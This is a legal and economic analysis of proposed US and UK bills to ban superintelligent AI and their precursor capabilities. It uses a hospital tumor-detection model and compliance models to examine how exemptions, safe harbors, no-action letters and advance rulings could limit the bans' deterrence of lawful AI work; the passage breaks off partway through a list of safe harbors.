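# Safe harbors, exemptions and advance rulings for limiting the side effects of a ban on superintelligent AI

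## The proposed bans on superintelligence and the lawful work they could deter

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. Some researchers and politicians believe that nobody could reliably control such a system, and in September 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills to ban it. Both bills would create serious crimes and restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence. They cover precursors because a ban that took effect only after somebody had built superintelligence would come too late.

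A ban on one kind of conduct, its target, can also deter people from conduct that lawmakers never meant to prohibit. This deterrent effect is the ban's spillover. Suppose a hospital has trained a model to find early lung tumors on CT scans. The model is a narrow system, meaning one designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks, and no supporter of a ban wants to stop it. To keep it up to date, the hospital's engineers use an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself, to test changes to the model overnight and keep those that help. Then a ban comes into force that punishes automated AI research with prison. The hospital's lawyer cannot promise the board that a prosecutor would leave the overnight runs alone, so the board drops the model. Some patients get their diagnoses later as a result, and the risk from superintelligence is no lower.

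Lawmakers can limit this kind of loss in four main ways: exemptions, safe harbors, no-action letters and advance rulings. All of them give people like the hospital's board some assurance before they act. How much assurance people would need depends on how the bans define their target, what state of mind they punish and which defenses they allow.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. A draft data center bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes that call and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among those who made it.

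### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. Earlier that month, Sanders's office had described the aim as a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control". Loss of control is hard to write into a criminal offense because nobody can measure it before it happens, and the bill relies on performance and capabilities instead.

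According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the proposed Sanders ban defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition used to be wider. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill as introduced uses only "exceeds", according to an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). An AI assistant that did many office jobs as well as a competent clerk, but no better, would meet the early definition but not the later one. The later definition's "most" is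 also harder to meet than "a broad range", since a system could outdo people in dozens of fields but not in most. The early summary also covered any system that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the stated level, which would have exposed a model's publisher to liability for what others might turn it into.

None of this applies to the hospital, because its model may well beat radiologists at finding tumors, but that is only one task. If the bill contained only the two definitions of superintelligence and a ban on what they describe, it would probably have little effect on narrow systems.

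But the bill also prohibits systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen quotes the text in a November 2026 article for Reason, a libertarian magazine. The term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and use inside the developer's own organization counts as deployment. The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

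Some harmless systems have one of these traits. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. Banks pay security firms to test their networks by breaking into them, using tools designed to get around restrictions. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps drug companies discard them, but someone else could use it to find a poison. Some diagnostic models keep learning from new scans after installation, so in a sense they modify their own functions. The hospital's coding agent automates a small piece of AI research every night.

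Whether the bill covers such systems depends on how a court would read "could lead to". If those words limit the whole list, a prosecutor would have to show that this poker program's bluffing could lead to superintelligence. That claim would be absurd, so the program would be safe from prosecution. If each of the six traits counts as a precursor just because Congress listed it, bluffing is enough. Schlangen reads the bill the second way. The first reading seems more sensible, but a board facing prison terms will want more assurance than that.

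The verbs also broaden who is covered. "Possess" covers a university that keeps a copy of a model on its servers, and "fund" covers a charity that pays for the research. Both may lack the expertise to judge which traits a system displays.

Schlangen has a different complaint, that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading AI companies have already built. Part of the evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.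 Schlangen grants that one could argue over whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

This is a good argument that the bill would stop a lot of existing work, but a weaker one about spillover, because the sponsors call these systems dangerous and appear to want them stopped. The spillover would affect the companies' customers. For example, a hospital that runs a leading company's model to draft its radiology reports would possess and deploy a system with a listed trait, even though it doesn't use the model's hacking or AI research abilities.

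Besides the two prohibitions, the bill would pause work on advanced AI. The section-by-section summary that Stan cites defines advanced AI as systems whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, is at least 10^25 FLOP. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a license from the department, called a charter, to lawfully build or sell advanced AI.

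A threshold in operations is much easier to follow than a list of traits, because a developer can calculate its total before it starts. The tumor model would fall far below the threshold. A hospital that adapts someone else's very large model to its own scans would still face some doubt, because it is not obvious whether the operations used to build the large model count toward the hospital's total.

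Under the penalties described in Sanders and Casar's summary, individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and organizations face what it calls the "corporate death penalty," a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the pause and the prohibitions.

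Schlangen reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means that a person knew of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. If the offense required intent, the hospital would be fairly well protected, since nobody there means to build a precursor to superintelligence. A recklessness standard removes much of that protection. It also means that once the lawyer has written a memo warning that the overnight runs might fall under the act, the memo is evidence that the board knew of the risk.

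Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reports. He is right about the pause, because small systems fall below its threshold. But his assurance does not cover the ban on precursor traits, which, as Schlangen describes it, depends on what a system can do, whatever its size. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no exemption for narrow systems or for research, and a sponsor's remark to reporters would carry little weight in court against the text of a statute.

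The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. Cappelletti gives it "long odds" under Republican control, and even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group whose chief executive praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wants "a more measured approach". But later bills may reuse its wording. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds, and hoped for Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A narrower ban that borrowed its language from S. 5493 could leave the hospital's engineers in the same position, because automated AI research is the only listed activity they do.

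### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British proposal comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, was due to propose the bill on September 8, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). It is a private member's bill, which an individual member brings without the government's backing, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that such bills very rarely become law. The draft of May 2026, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is nevertheless a full statute of 42 sections, and it shows in detail how a determined drafter would write a ban.

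Section 3 of the British proposal defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage British national security because it can neutralize, displace, get around, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike the American definition, it does not mention human-level performance. A tumor detector falls far outside this definition. Even a model that was better than people at nearly everything would fall outside it if it could not defeat these institutions.

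As in the American bill, the spillover comes from the precursors. Section 5 deals with precursor skills, capabilities whose growth is a reasonable sign that superintelligence is near. The home secretary must specify four of them by regulation:

- cyberattack, meaning the capability to gain unauthorized access to information systems
- human manipulation, meaning the capability to persuade or deceive people into seriously harmful acts
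- financial resource acquisition, meaning the capability to obtain or direct enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- high-risk technology development, which includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and also vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm"

A system has such a skill only if it can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the steps that matter. A program that suggests trades to a fund manager therefore does not have the financial skill, but one that runs a portfolio by itself might. The manipulation skill has a small exception for persuading people to express opinions or to do other things that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression. The technology skill has no similar exception for ordinary engineering. Any car can cause physical harm, so an AI system that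 designed cars without supervision would arguably have the skill, although under the draft it also matters whether the technology presents a substantial risk to public safety.

Section 6 adds precursor accelerants, which are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if somebody achieved them. The home secretary must specify automated AI research and development as one. Its definition covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research to a substantial extent, and the examples include designing, training, testing and optimizing "AI systems or their components". The hospital's coding agent fits this description fairly well. Material autonomy requires both that the system decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work, and that no human being has specified or approved these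 before each material stage. If an engineer signs off on every material stage in advance, the agent lacks material autonomy. This gives the hospital a clear way to comply, but it loses most of the benefit of running the agent overnight.

Section 14 makes it an offense to intentionally engage in activities that fit the description of an accelerant. A person commits the main offense, in section 7, by intentionally engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" superintelligence, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Under section 7(2), activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include any designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, is improving a capability that would work equally well without consent. On the face of the draft,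 the firm could commit the intentional offense even if it had never considered superintelligence.

Section 7(3) then rules out the defenses that such a firm would naturally raise. For the intentional offense, it is no defense that the activities were meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that they followed a voluntary code of practice, or that they were an adjunct to research for other purposes. ControlAI presumably wanted this because every AI company expects its products to do good and most have a safety policy, so allowing these defenses would leave little of the ban. But the rule also applies to people whose other purpose is genuine. An evaluator who trains a model to attack computers, in order to measure how dangerous it might become in the wrong hands, could not use that purpose as a defense at trial. Excluding voluntary codes also limits how a safe harbor could be added to this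 scheme, because an industry standard would give no protection unless legislation required people to follow it.

The reckless form of the offense takes more steps to prove. Section 8 requires a substantial risk that the activities could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The accused must also have failed to give the risk due consideration, or have proceeded despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. This is broader than the usual American idea of recklessness because a person who never thought about the risk can be guilty. Section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk wherever the person's activities have materially improved a precursor skill or have a material connection with one. The draft leaves open what evidence, if any, would rebut the presumption. The prosecution must still prove that the accused failed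 to act as a reasonable person would have, but the presumption removes the defense that a developer of a narrow system would most want to raise, that its work had no realistic chance of leading to superintelligence.

A reasonable developer's conduct will depend largely on section 13, which obliges the home secretary to prescribe precautions against material improvements in precursor skills, such as filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the wrong behavior. The precautions apply to everyone who develops an AI system, including the hospital, because section 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify. But the burden on each person must be proportionate to the risk that their activities will materially improve a precursor skill, so the burden for the tumor model might be close to nothing. The home secretary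 must also lay before Parliament the reasons for thinking that the precautions restrict no more than they need to.

Under the draft, a developer who takes all the prescribed precautions could still be prosecuted. Section 8(3) makes failure to comply enough to establish recklessness if it is materially connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary, but no clause makes compliance enough to disprove recklessness. Courts must also consider whether any extra precautions were adequate, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the person ignored warnings or test results. The regulations may set thresholds for what counts as a material improvement, but only as evidence, and under section 13(3) that evidence is not conclusive. A developer below the threshold therefore has a good argument but is not guaranteed to succeed with it.

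The maximum sentence for an individual under section 17 is life imprisonment. Organizations face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court may add daily fines if the offense continues. On conviction the court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of relevant models, training data, source code and hardware. A hospital could lose a collection of scans built up over decades. Section 18 applies the same penalties to the accelerant offense in section 14, so the overnight runs carry the same maximum as a deliberate attempt at superintelligence, though the judge must take account of the offender's role and any steps to limit the risk. Failure to take the prescribed precautions is a lesser offense, punishable by a fine. Section 20, which sets that penalty, contains a drafting error. It refers to an offense under section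 13(7), which covers the home secretary's duty to review the assessment, but the offense is in section 13(9).

Under Section 22, an individual who is partly responsible for another person's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it. This could reach a contractor who labels scans. The section gives individuals, but not organizations, an affirmative defense, which is a ground of acquittal that the accused must raise and usually prove. The individual must show that he or she had no intention of taking part in activities that "would or might" amount to or contribute to an offense, could not reasonably have known of doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The words "or might" make the condition about knowledge hard to meet. For example, an engineer who has read about the act in a newspaper could reasonably have known that automated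 retraining might fall under it.

ControlAI's proposal addresses deterrence in one place. Section 23 requires regulations for a self-reporting regime, so that fear of a charge does not stop people from reporting accidents and unintended results. To be protected, a person must show that they had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offense. People who report others before coming under investigation themselves can have their own liability reduced. The regime helps a developer who finds that a completed training run has produced something alarming, but not one who is unsure whether to start a run.

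The timing is also a problem. The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the home secretary would have six months to make the self-reporting regulations and no deadline for prescribing precautions under section 13. The precursor provisions would have no effect until regulations specified the skills and accelerants. If those regulations came before the rules on self-reporting and precautions, developers would temporarily face the offenses without the rules meant to guide them.

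### The four devices

The May draft has a carve-out for free expression but none for narrow systems or research, and it has no procedure for the hospital to ask beforehand whether its plans are lawful. The four devices would fill these gaps in different ways.

An exemption, also called a carve-out, removes a listed kind of system, person or purpose from the ban. For example, a clause could exclude diagnostic medical software. A safe harbor is a published set of conditions that guarantees anyone who meets them protection from a stated liability. Under a safe harbor, a hospital's diagnostic software would remain within the scope of the ban, but no court could convict the hospital of the covered offense if it ran the required tests and kept the required records.

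With the other two devices, the hospital writes to the agency in charge and describes what it wants to do. It may get a no-action letter, in which the agency's staff say they will not recommend enforcement against the conduct described. Or it may get an advance ruling, which is an official answer to one applicant on whether its planned conduct is lawful. Unlike a license, an advance ruling is optional, and the hospital may go ahead on its own judgment without one.

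The burden of proof matters most if the hospital ends up in court. The entries below describe the usual arrangement, but a legislature can change any part of it.

| Device | Who issues it | General or individual | Whom it binds | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | The legislature, or an agency to which the legislature has given the power | General | Enforcers and courts | The prosecution, if the exemption is part of the definition of the offense; the accused, if the statute treats it as a defense |
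| Safe harbor | The legislature, or an agency by published rule | General | Enforcers and courts, for the stated liability only | Usually the person who claims protection, who must show that the conditions were met |
| No-action letter | The staff of an agency | Individual | Nobody, strictly speaking; the staff normally keep to it, but courts and other enforcers need not | Unchanged: the prosecution must still prove the offense, and the recipient can point to the letter as evidence of good faith |
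| Advance ruling | An agency with legal authority to rule | Individual | The agency, toward that applicant and on the facts described | The applicant, who must show that its conduct matched those facts |

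## How the risk of prosecution deters lawful work, and what a guarantee changes

The hospital's board drops its tumor model before any prosecutor has taken an interest in it. It is weighing a modest benefit against a very large but unlikely penalty. The law professor Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee analyzed such choices in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

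In their model, a developer chooses a level x, which could be the capability of the system it builds. A higher x brings the developer a larger benefit, B(x), but also puts other people at more risk. The developer doesn't know where a court will set the legal limit, only how likely each possible limit is. F(x) is the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, in which case the court finds a violation. If the penalty is a fixed amount L, the developer does best to choose the x that maximizes

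B(x) − F(x)·L

Suppose a firm with a turnover of £5 billion is considering a lawful project worth £4 million, and its lawyers put the chance of a conviction at 1 percent. A conviction would bring a fine of £500 million, or 10 percent of turnover, the top rate in the British draft for a firm of this size. The expected cost of the fine is £5 million, more than the project is worth, so the firm abandons it. The firm would go ahead only if it believed the chance was below 0.8 percent, and few lawyers could tell 0.8 percent from 1 percent under a statute that no court has yet interpreted.

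The same risk would not stop a project worth £200 million. So the threat of a fine tends to deter work of modest value first, while a company that expects a fortune from something close to superintelligence may carry on. And because the fine depends on the whole firm's turnover, a large drug company risks far more than a start-up does on the same small AI project.

### Too much caution and too little

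Many developers can scale a project back instead of dropping it. Whether they scale it back too far depends on how fast the expected penalty and the expected harm to other people, H(x), grow with x. At the ideal level, x*, a small further step would add as much harm as benefit, so the benefit of that step equals H′(x*), where the prime means the rate of change. A developer at x* who faces a fixed penalty L compares this benefit with the expected penalty the step would add, L·F′(x*). The developer stops short of x* if the added penalty is larger than the added harm, and goes past x* if it is smaller.

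For the hospital's coding agent, x can be measured crudely as the number of hours the agent works before an engineer checks it. Suppose that at x* one more hour would add £100,000 of expected harm, and that the fine is £500 million. If the extra hour raises the chance of conviction by 0.1 percentage points, it adds £500,000 to the expected fine, five times the harm, and the developer holds back too much. If it raises the chance by only 0.01 points, it adds £50,000, and the developer has too little reason to stop. The developer's incentive depends on how fast the chance of conviction rises with x, which can be quite different from how high the chance is.

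Calfee and Craswell concentrate on a different penalty, one equal to the expected harm itself. A developer at x* then gains or loses from a further step according to the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]·H′(x*) − F′(x*)·H(x*)

The term with 1 − F(x*) reflects the chance of escaping liability, and it pushes toward too little caution. The term with F′(x*) pushes toward too much, because each added bit of caution also lowers the chance of having to pay anything. Earlier work on deterrence mostly overlooked this second effect because it treated the chance of punishment as depending on police effort, not on how bad the conduct was. That is reasonable for murder, which a person either commits or doesn't, so nobody can overcomply. A ban on superintelligence alone might be similar, but the precursor provisions are different because an agent can automate a little AI research or a lot.

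Calfee and Craswell show that developers will often be too cautious even if the possible limits are spread evenly around x*, so that a court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Too little caution is most likely where the ideal is to reduce the risk almost to zero, because the penalty for a slight violation is then small too. Supporters of a ban want almost no risk of superintelligence, but a fixed fine of hundreds of millions of pounds is large even for a slight violation, so the hospital can take little comfort from this exception. The British figure is a maximum, however, and developers would be less overcautious if courts reliably imposed small fines for slight violations.

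The model also casts doubt on the common advice that lawmakers should raise penalties in proportion to the difficulty of catching offenders, so that if one offender in ten is caught, the fine is ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that where people can lower their chance of conviction by behaving better, the right multiplier is smaller, and sometimes less than one. In the example above, where another hour adds 0.1 points to the chance of conviction, a fine of £100 million would bring the developer to the ideal level, and the extra deterrence from a £500 million fine would fall on lawful work.

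### Why prison makes the effect stronger

These calculations assume a firm that cares only about its average profit. A large firm can come close to that, because its shareholders usually have other investments. A person who might go to prison can't spread that risk.

A risk-averse person will pay more than the average loss to avoid a gamble. Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be too cautious when the penalty equals the harm. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a prison term. A 1 percent chance of serving the American bill's maximum of 20 years averages out to about ten weeks in prison. Most convicted people would probably get less than the maximum, but few engineers would accept even a much smaller chance of 20 years in prison for a routine software update.

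The firm gets the £4 million, while the engineer who approves the overnight runs may get nothing extra for them. The firm can pay the engineer's legal fees but can't serve the engineer's prison sentence. An engineer or a director may therefore block a project that is well worth the risk to the firm, so the firm's own calculation understates the spillover.

### A guarantee below a line

A safe harbor with a line at s sets F to zero for every x up to s, because courts can no longer place the limit below s. We assume for now that the chance of conviction above s stays the same.

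Three hypothetical firms use coding agents to improve their own AI models. Each has a turnover of £5 billion and can have an engineer check the agent every 2, 8 or 24 hours. Without a guarantee, the chance of conviction is 0.1, 0.6 or 2 percent respectively, which makes the expected fine £0.5 million, £3 million or £10 million. The table gives each firm's best choice under three rules. All the figures are invented.

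| Firm | Benefit at 2, 8 and 24 hours (£ million) | No guarantee | Safe harbor up to 8 hours | Certain liability above 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 3, 5, 6 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Drug company | 4, 10, 18 | 24 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Chip designer | 5, 15, 40 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 8 hours |

With the safe harbor, the hospital group moves from checking every two hours to checking every eight, which is the limit. It had stayed at two hours only because moving to eight would have added £2.5 million to its expected fine for a benefit of £2 million. A safe harbor is meant to prevent the ban from deterring lawful work in this way.

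The drug company moves from 24 hours down to the line at eight, because it now keeps the full £10 million there, compared with an expected £8 million at 24 hours after allowing for the fine. The chip designer stays at 24 hours, where it can expect £30 million, compared with £15 million at the line. In general, a developer above the line moves down to it if the expected penalty it escapes, F(x)·L, is larger than the benefit it gives up, B(x) − B(s). No developer below the line moves above it, because conduct above the line is as risky as before.

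A safe harbor can also lead companies to do less. If running an agent for 24 hours without a check is dangerous, it is good that the drug company stops. But if it is harmless, the company has given up £8 million of lawful benefit, while the hospital group has added only £2 million. The drug company still prefers this outcome because it no longer has to worry about the fine, but the total benefit is smaller. A lawmaker therefore can't assume that any safe harbor is better than none. Much depends on where the line is set, and a line set too high would protect dangerous work.

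People seem to move toward such lines. In *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025), Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas and a former tax lawyer, gives the example of lobbyists whom the government promises not to question if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official. She expects them to spend exactly $10. When she practiced law, she also saw clients tailor merger terms to fit a safe harbor they had no duty to use.

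Italian taxes provide better evidence. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) studied a policy that told small firms and self-employed people the revenue threshold above which their audit risk would drop. Using more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016, they found that taxpayers clustered on the low-risk side. They estimated that declared revenues were 6.3 to 7.7 percent higher on average than if the thresholds had been secret. The policy was weaker than a safe harbor because it lowered the risk of an audit without ruling out liability, and the estimate depends on a model of what taxpayers would otherwise have done. Still, the study suggests that ordinary businesses respond to a published threshold even when it offers much less than immunity.

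Developers may accept quite a low limit in return for certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov explain in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when the law becomes vaguer, a firm gains almost nothing from slightly adjusting its conduct, because that conduct was already the best it could manage, but the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval hurts it directly. This is why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favorable. Lawmakers therefore have a reason not to take the industry's acceptance of a safe harbor as proof that the limit is in the right place.

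### What a ruling costs by comparison

An advance ruling can also reduce F to zero or close to it, but only for the firm that applied for it. Suppose an application costs £500,000, waiting for the ruling reduces a project's value by a quarter, and the agency approves 80 percent of applications. A project worth £4 million would then bring in £1.9 million on average after the application cost, so a firm that would otherwise have abandoned it should apply. A project worth less than about £830,000 would not repay the application cost, and the firm would still abandon it. A free safe harbor would let both projects go ahead if they met its conditions.

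The tests and records that a safe harbor requires also cost money, so it is not entirely free. But a developer can see these costs in advance and can start as soon as it has met the conditions, which makes a safe harbor better for small and similar projects. A ruling is better for unusual projects well above the line. With a ruling, the chip designer could keep its agent running for 24 hours without the expected fine of £10 million, whereas the safe harbor would protect it only if it cut back to eight hours. Some applicants who would qualify for a ruling may have other reasons not to apply for one.

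*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that greater legal uncertainty benefits firms that care only about average profit, if they act only with preapproval from a cautious regulator. This is probably because a cautious regulator with a clear standard would refuse, while a less predictable one sometimes approves. A firm that is refused loses its application and the project but isn't fined. The finding doesn't extend to the hospital if it decides for itself, because a wrong guess could lead to a conviction.

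### Certain safety and certain liability

Lawmakers can also draw a line and make everything above it a definite violation, which Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, calls a sure shipwreck. Morse argues that sure shipwrecks and safe harbors create different incentives, even though they may look like mirror images. The title of a short note on the article, Dalhousie University's *convergence versus bunching* (2015), refers to this contrast.

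The firms in the table show how the difference could arise. A sure shipwreck above eight hours makes the drug company and the chip designer cut back to eight, since neither can justify a certain fine of £500 million. It doesn't help the hospital group, which still faces a 0.6 percent chance of conviction at eight hours and so stays at two. A safe harbor up to eight hours leads developers on both sides of that line to move to it, except those with the most to gain, who stay where they were. A sure shipwreck is therefore better at stopping conduct that lawmakers are sure they don't want, while a safe harbor is better at limiting spillover.

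The proposed bans contain rules that resemble sure shipwrecks, which specify conduct that is certain to break the law, such as the American pause on training above 10^25 FLOP. But they give the hospital no safe harbor, because neither staying below that threshold nor taking all the British precautions guarantees protection.

In *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion*, Stumpff Morrison (2013) recommends that statutes keep a vague general standard but add fixed outcomes, safe or "unsafe", for the situations most likely to arise. He calls the result "a sort of synthetic case law in advance". For a ban on superintelligence, the definite violations might include very large training runs aimed at general capability, and the safe cases might include routine updates to diagnostic software. The vague standard would then govern only the cases in between. This would suit a new ban,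 which has no past judgments to draw on, but the drafters would have to guess correctly which situations will be common.

### Does a safe harbor make everything outside it look unlawful?

The calculations so far assume that the chance of conviction above the line stays the same. Critics of safe harbors can reasonably doubt this, because once the law describes what is safe, a prosecutor or a nervous insurer may treat the description as a complete list of what is allowed. In the example, the chip designer would give up its 24-hour runs if it came to believe that their chance of leading to conviction had risen from 2 percent to more than 5 percent.

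Morse (2025) points out in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that a safe harbor only establishes that certain facts comply with the law. It doesn't address any others, yet people may treat those others as illegal. She thinks this harm is especially likely when intermediaries (organizations that stand between the government and the people affected) apply the safe harbor.

The University of Texas School of Law article describes one of her cases, E-Verify, a federal database that American employers use to check whether a new employee may legally work. An employer that checks is safe from penalties even if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. A person missing from the database can prove eligibility with other documents, such as a green card. But some employers would rather not train their staff to examine these, and they may turn away anyone the database doesn't confirm, including people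 whose names are misspelled.

In 2004, the Texas state education agency told school districts that it would not flag their special education policies for audit if no more than 8.5 percent of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent. The agency withdrew the threshold in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

A third case comes from college sports. In the 1990s the federal Department of Education promised to treat a college's program as nondiscriminatory if the shares of men and women among its athletes were close to their shares of the student body. The rule encouraged colleges to add places for women, and many could have met the target that way, but some cut men's teams instead. They tended to cut wrestling and gymnastics, which brought in no revenue and had few powerful supporters, and left football alone.

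A ban on superintelligence could lead to similar behavior. A cloud company might refuse to rent computers to anyone whose project fell outside the safe harbor, because checking each project would cost more than the lost business. A hospital that could meet the conditions for only some of its models might keep the profitable ones and drop a model for a rare disease.

Morse answers that "safe harbors are not the same thing as bright line rules", and legally she is right. Legislators can reinforce this distinction by stating in the ban that failing to qualify for a safe harbor is not evidence of an offense. That clause should help in court, because the judge has to follow it, but it would do less to change the behavior of the cloud company, which can choose its customers.

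The Texas case also shows that it matters a lot where the line is drawn. When the agency set the limit at 8.5 percent, the statewide share was well above it, so a typical district had to cut back to feel safe. The agency had also linked the figure to audits, which gave districts some reason to expect trouble if they exceeded it. If a safe harbor for AI covered most of the lawful work that people already do, far fewer developers would be outside it and harmed by the inference. The hospital would still be better off than with no safe harbor, as long as its overnight runs were covered.

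For the rest, a partial remedy, modeled on E-Verify, is to give people outside the safe harbor another recognized way to show that they are acting lawfully. An advance ruling could do this for an AI developer, as a green card does for a job applicant, though a cloud company would still have to be willing to accept it. Morse notes that people harmed by an intermediary can sometimes sue, and have the best chance if the intermediary has itself broken a law. A cloud company that merely turns down a customer usually hasn't broken one, so the developer may do better to negotiate, as Morse also suggests.

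## Exempting narrow AI systems and research

The hospital would need neither a safe harbor nor a ruling if its tumor model fell outside the ban. A drafter can try to exclude the model through the definition of the offense, a separate exemption or a defense. The wording may be nearly the same in each case, but the three approaches differ in who has to prove what.

The wording of an exemption can affect who has to prove that a system is narrow. If a ban makes it a crime to develop "an advanced AI system other than a narrow system", the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a hospital's tumor model is not narrow, because that is part of the offense. If the ban instead covers every advanced AI system and a later clause says "this act does not apply to narrow systems", the hospital may have to prove that the clause applies. In McKelvey v. United States (1922), the US Supreme Court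 held that an indictment need not rule out an exception that is separate from the definition of the offense, and that anyone who relies on such an exception must establish it.

English courts look more at substance. In R v Hunt (1987), the police had found a powder containing morphine. Regulations exempted preparations with no more than 0.2 percent morphine, and the House of Lords held that the prosecution had to prove the powder was too strong for the exemption. One reason was that an accused person can hardly analyze a powder the police have taken away. A hospital whose servers the police had seized could make the same argument.

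The accused usually has to prove a defense on the balance of probabilities. If a jury found the two sides' experts equally convincing on whether the tumor model was narrow, the hospital would be acquitted under the first wording but convicted if narrowness were a defense. A defense also does little to reassure a nervous board, because it can be used only after somebody has been charged.

However, a developer knows how it trained its model and a prosecutor may not, so a rule that always made the prosecution prove a system's breadth would be hard to enforce against the companies the ban targets. A reasonable compromise would put the burden of proof on the prosecution for small systems and on the developer for very large ones.

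### Aguirre's safe harbors and tiers

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes something close to this for civil liability. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine three properties:

- autonomy, which is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or can easily be made to
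- generality, which is strong if the system has a wide scope, does things nobody deliberately trained it to do, and can learn new tasks
- intelligence, which is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks

A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre counts GPT-4 as general only.

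Under his proposal, building or running a system that is strong in all three would be an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that American courts apply to things like explosives. Liability would be strict, so the developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Aguirre proposes this because fault is hard to trace when nobody fully understands how a system works and many companies had a hand in it. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. End users would not be liable. Judges could also halt activities that endangered the public.

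A developer could escape strict liability through any of five safe harbors:

- low compute, below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps described below
- weakness, meaning roughly that the system performs below human experts at its intended tasks
- narrowness, meaning a fixed and quite limited scope
- passivity, meaning that the system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification
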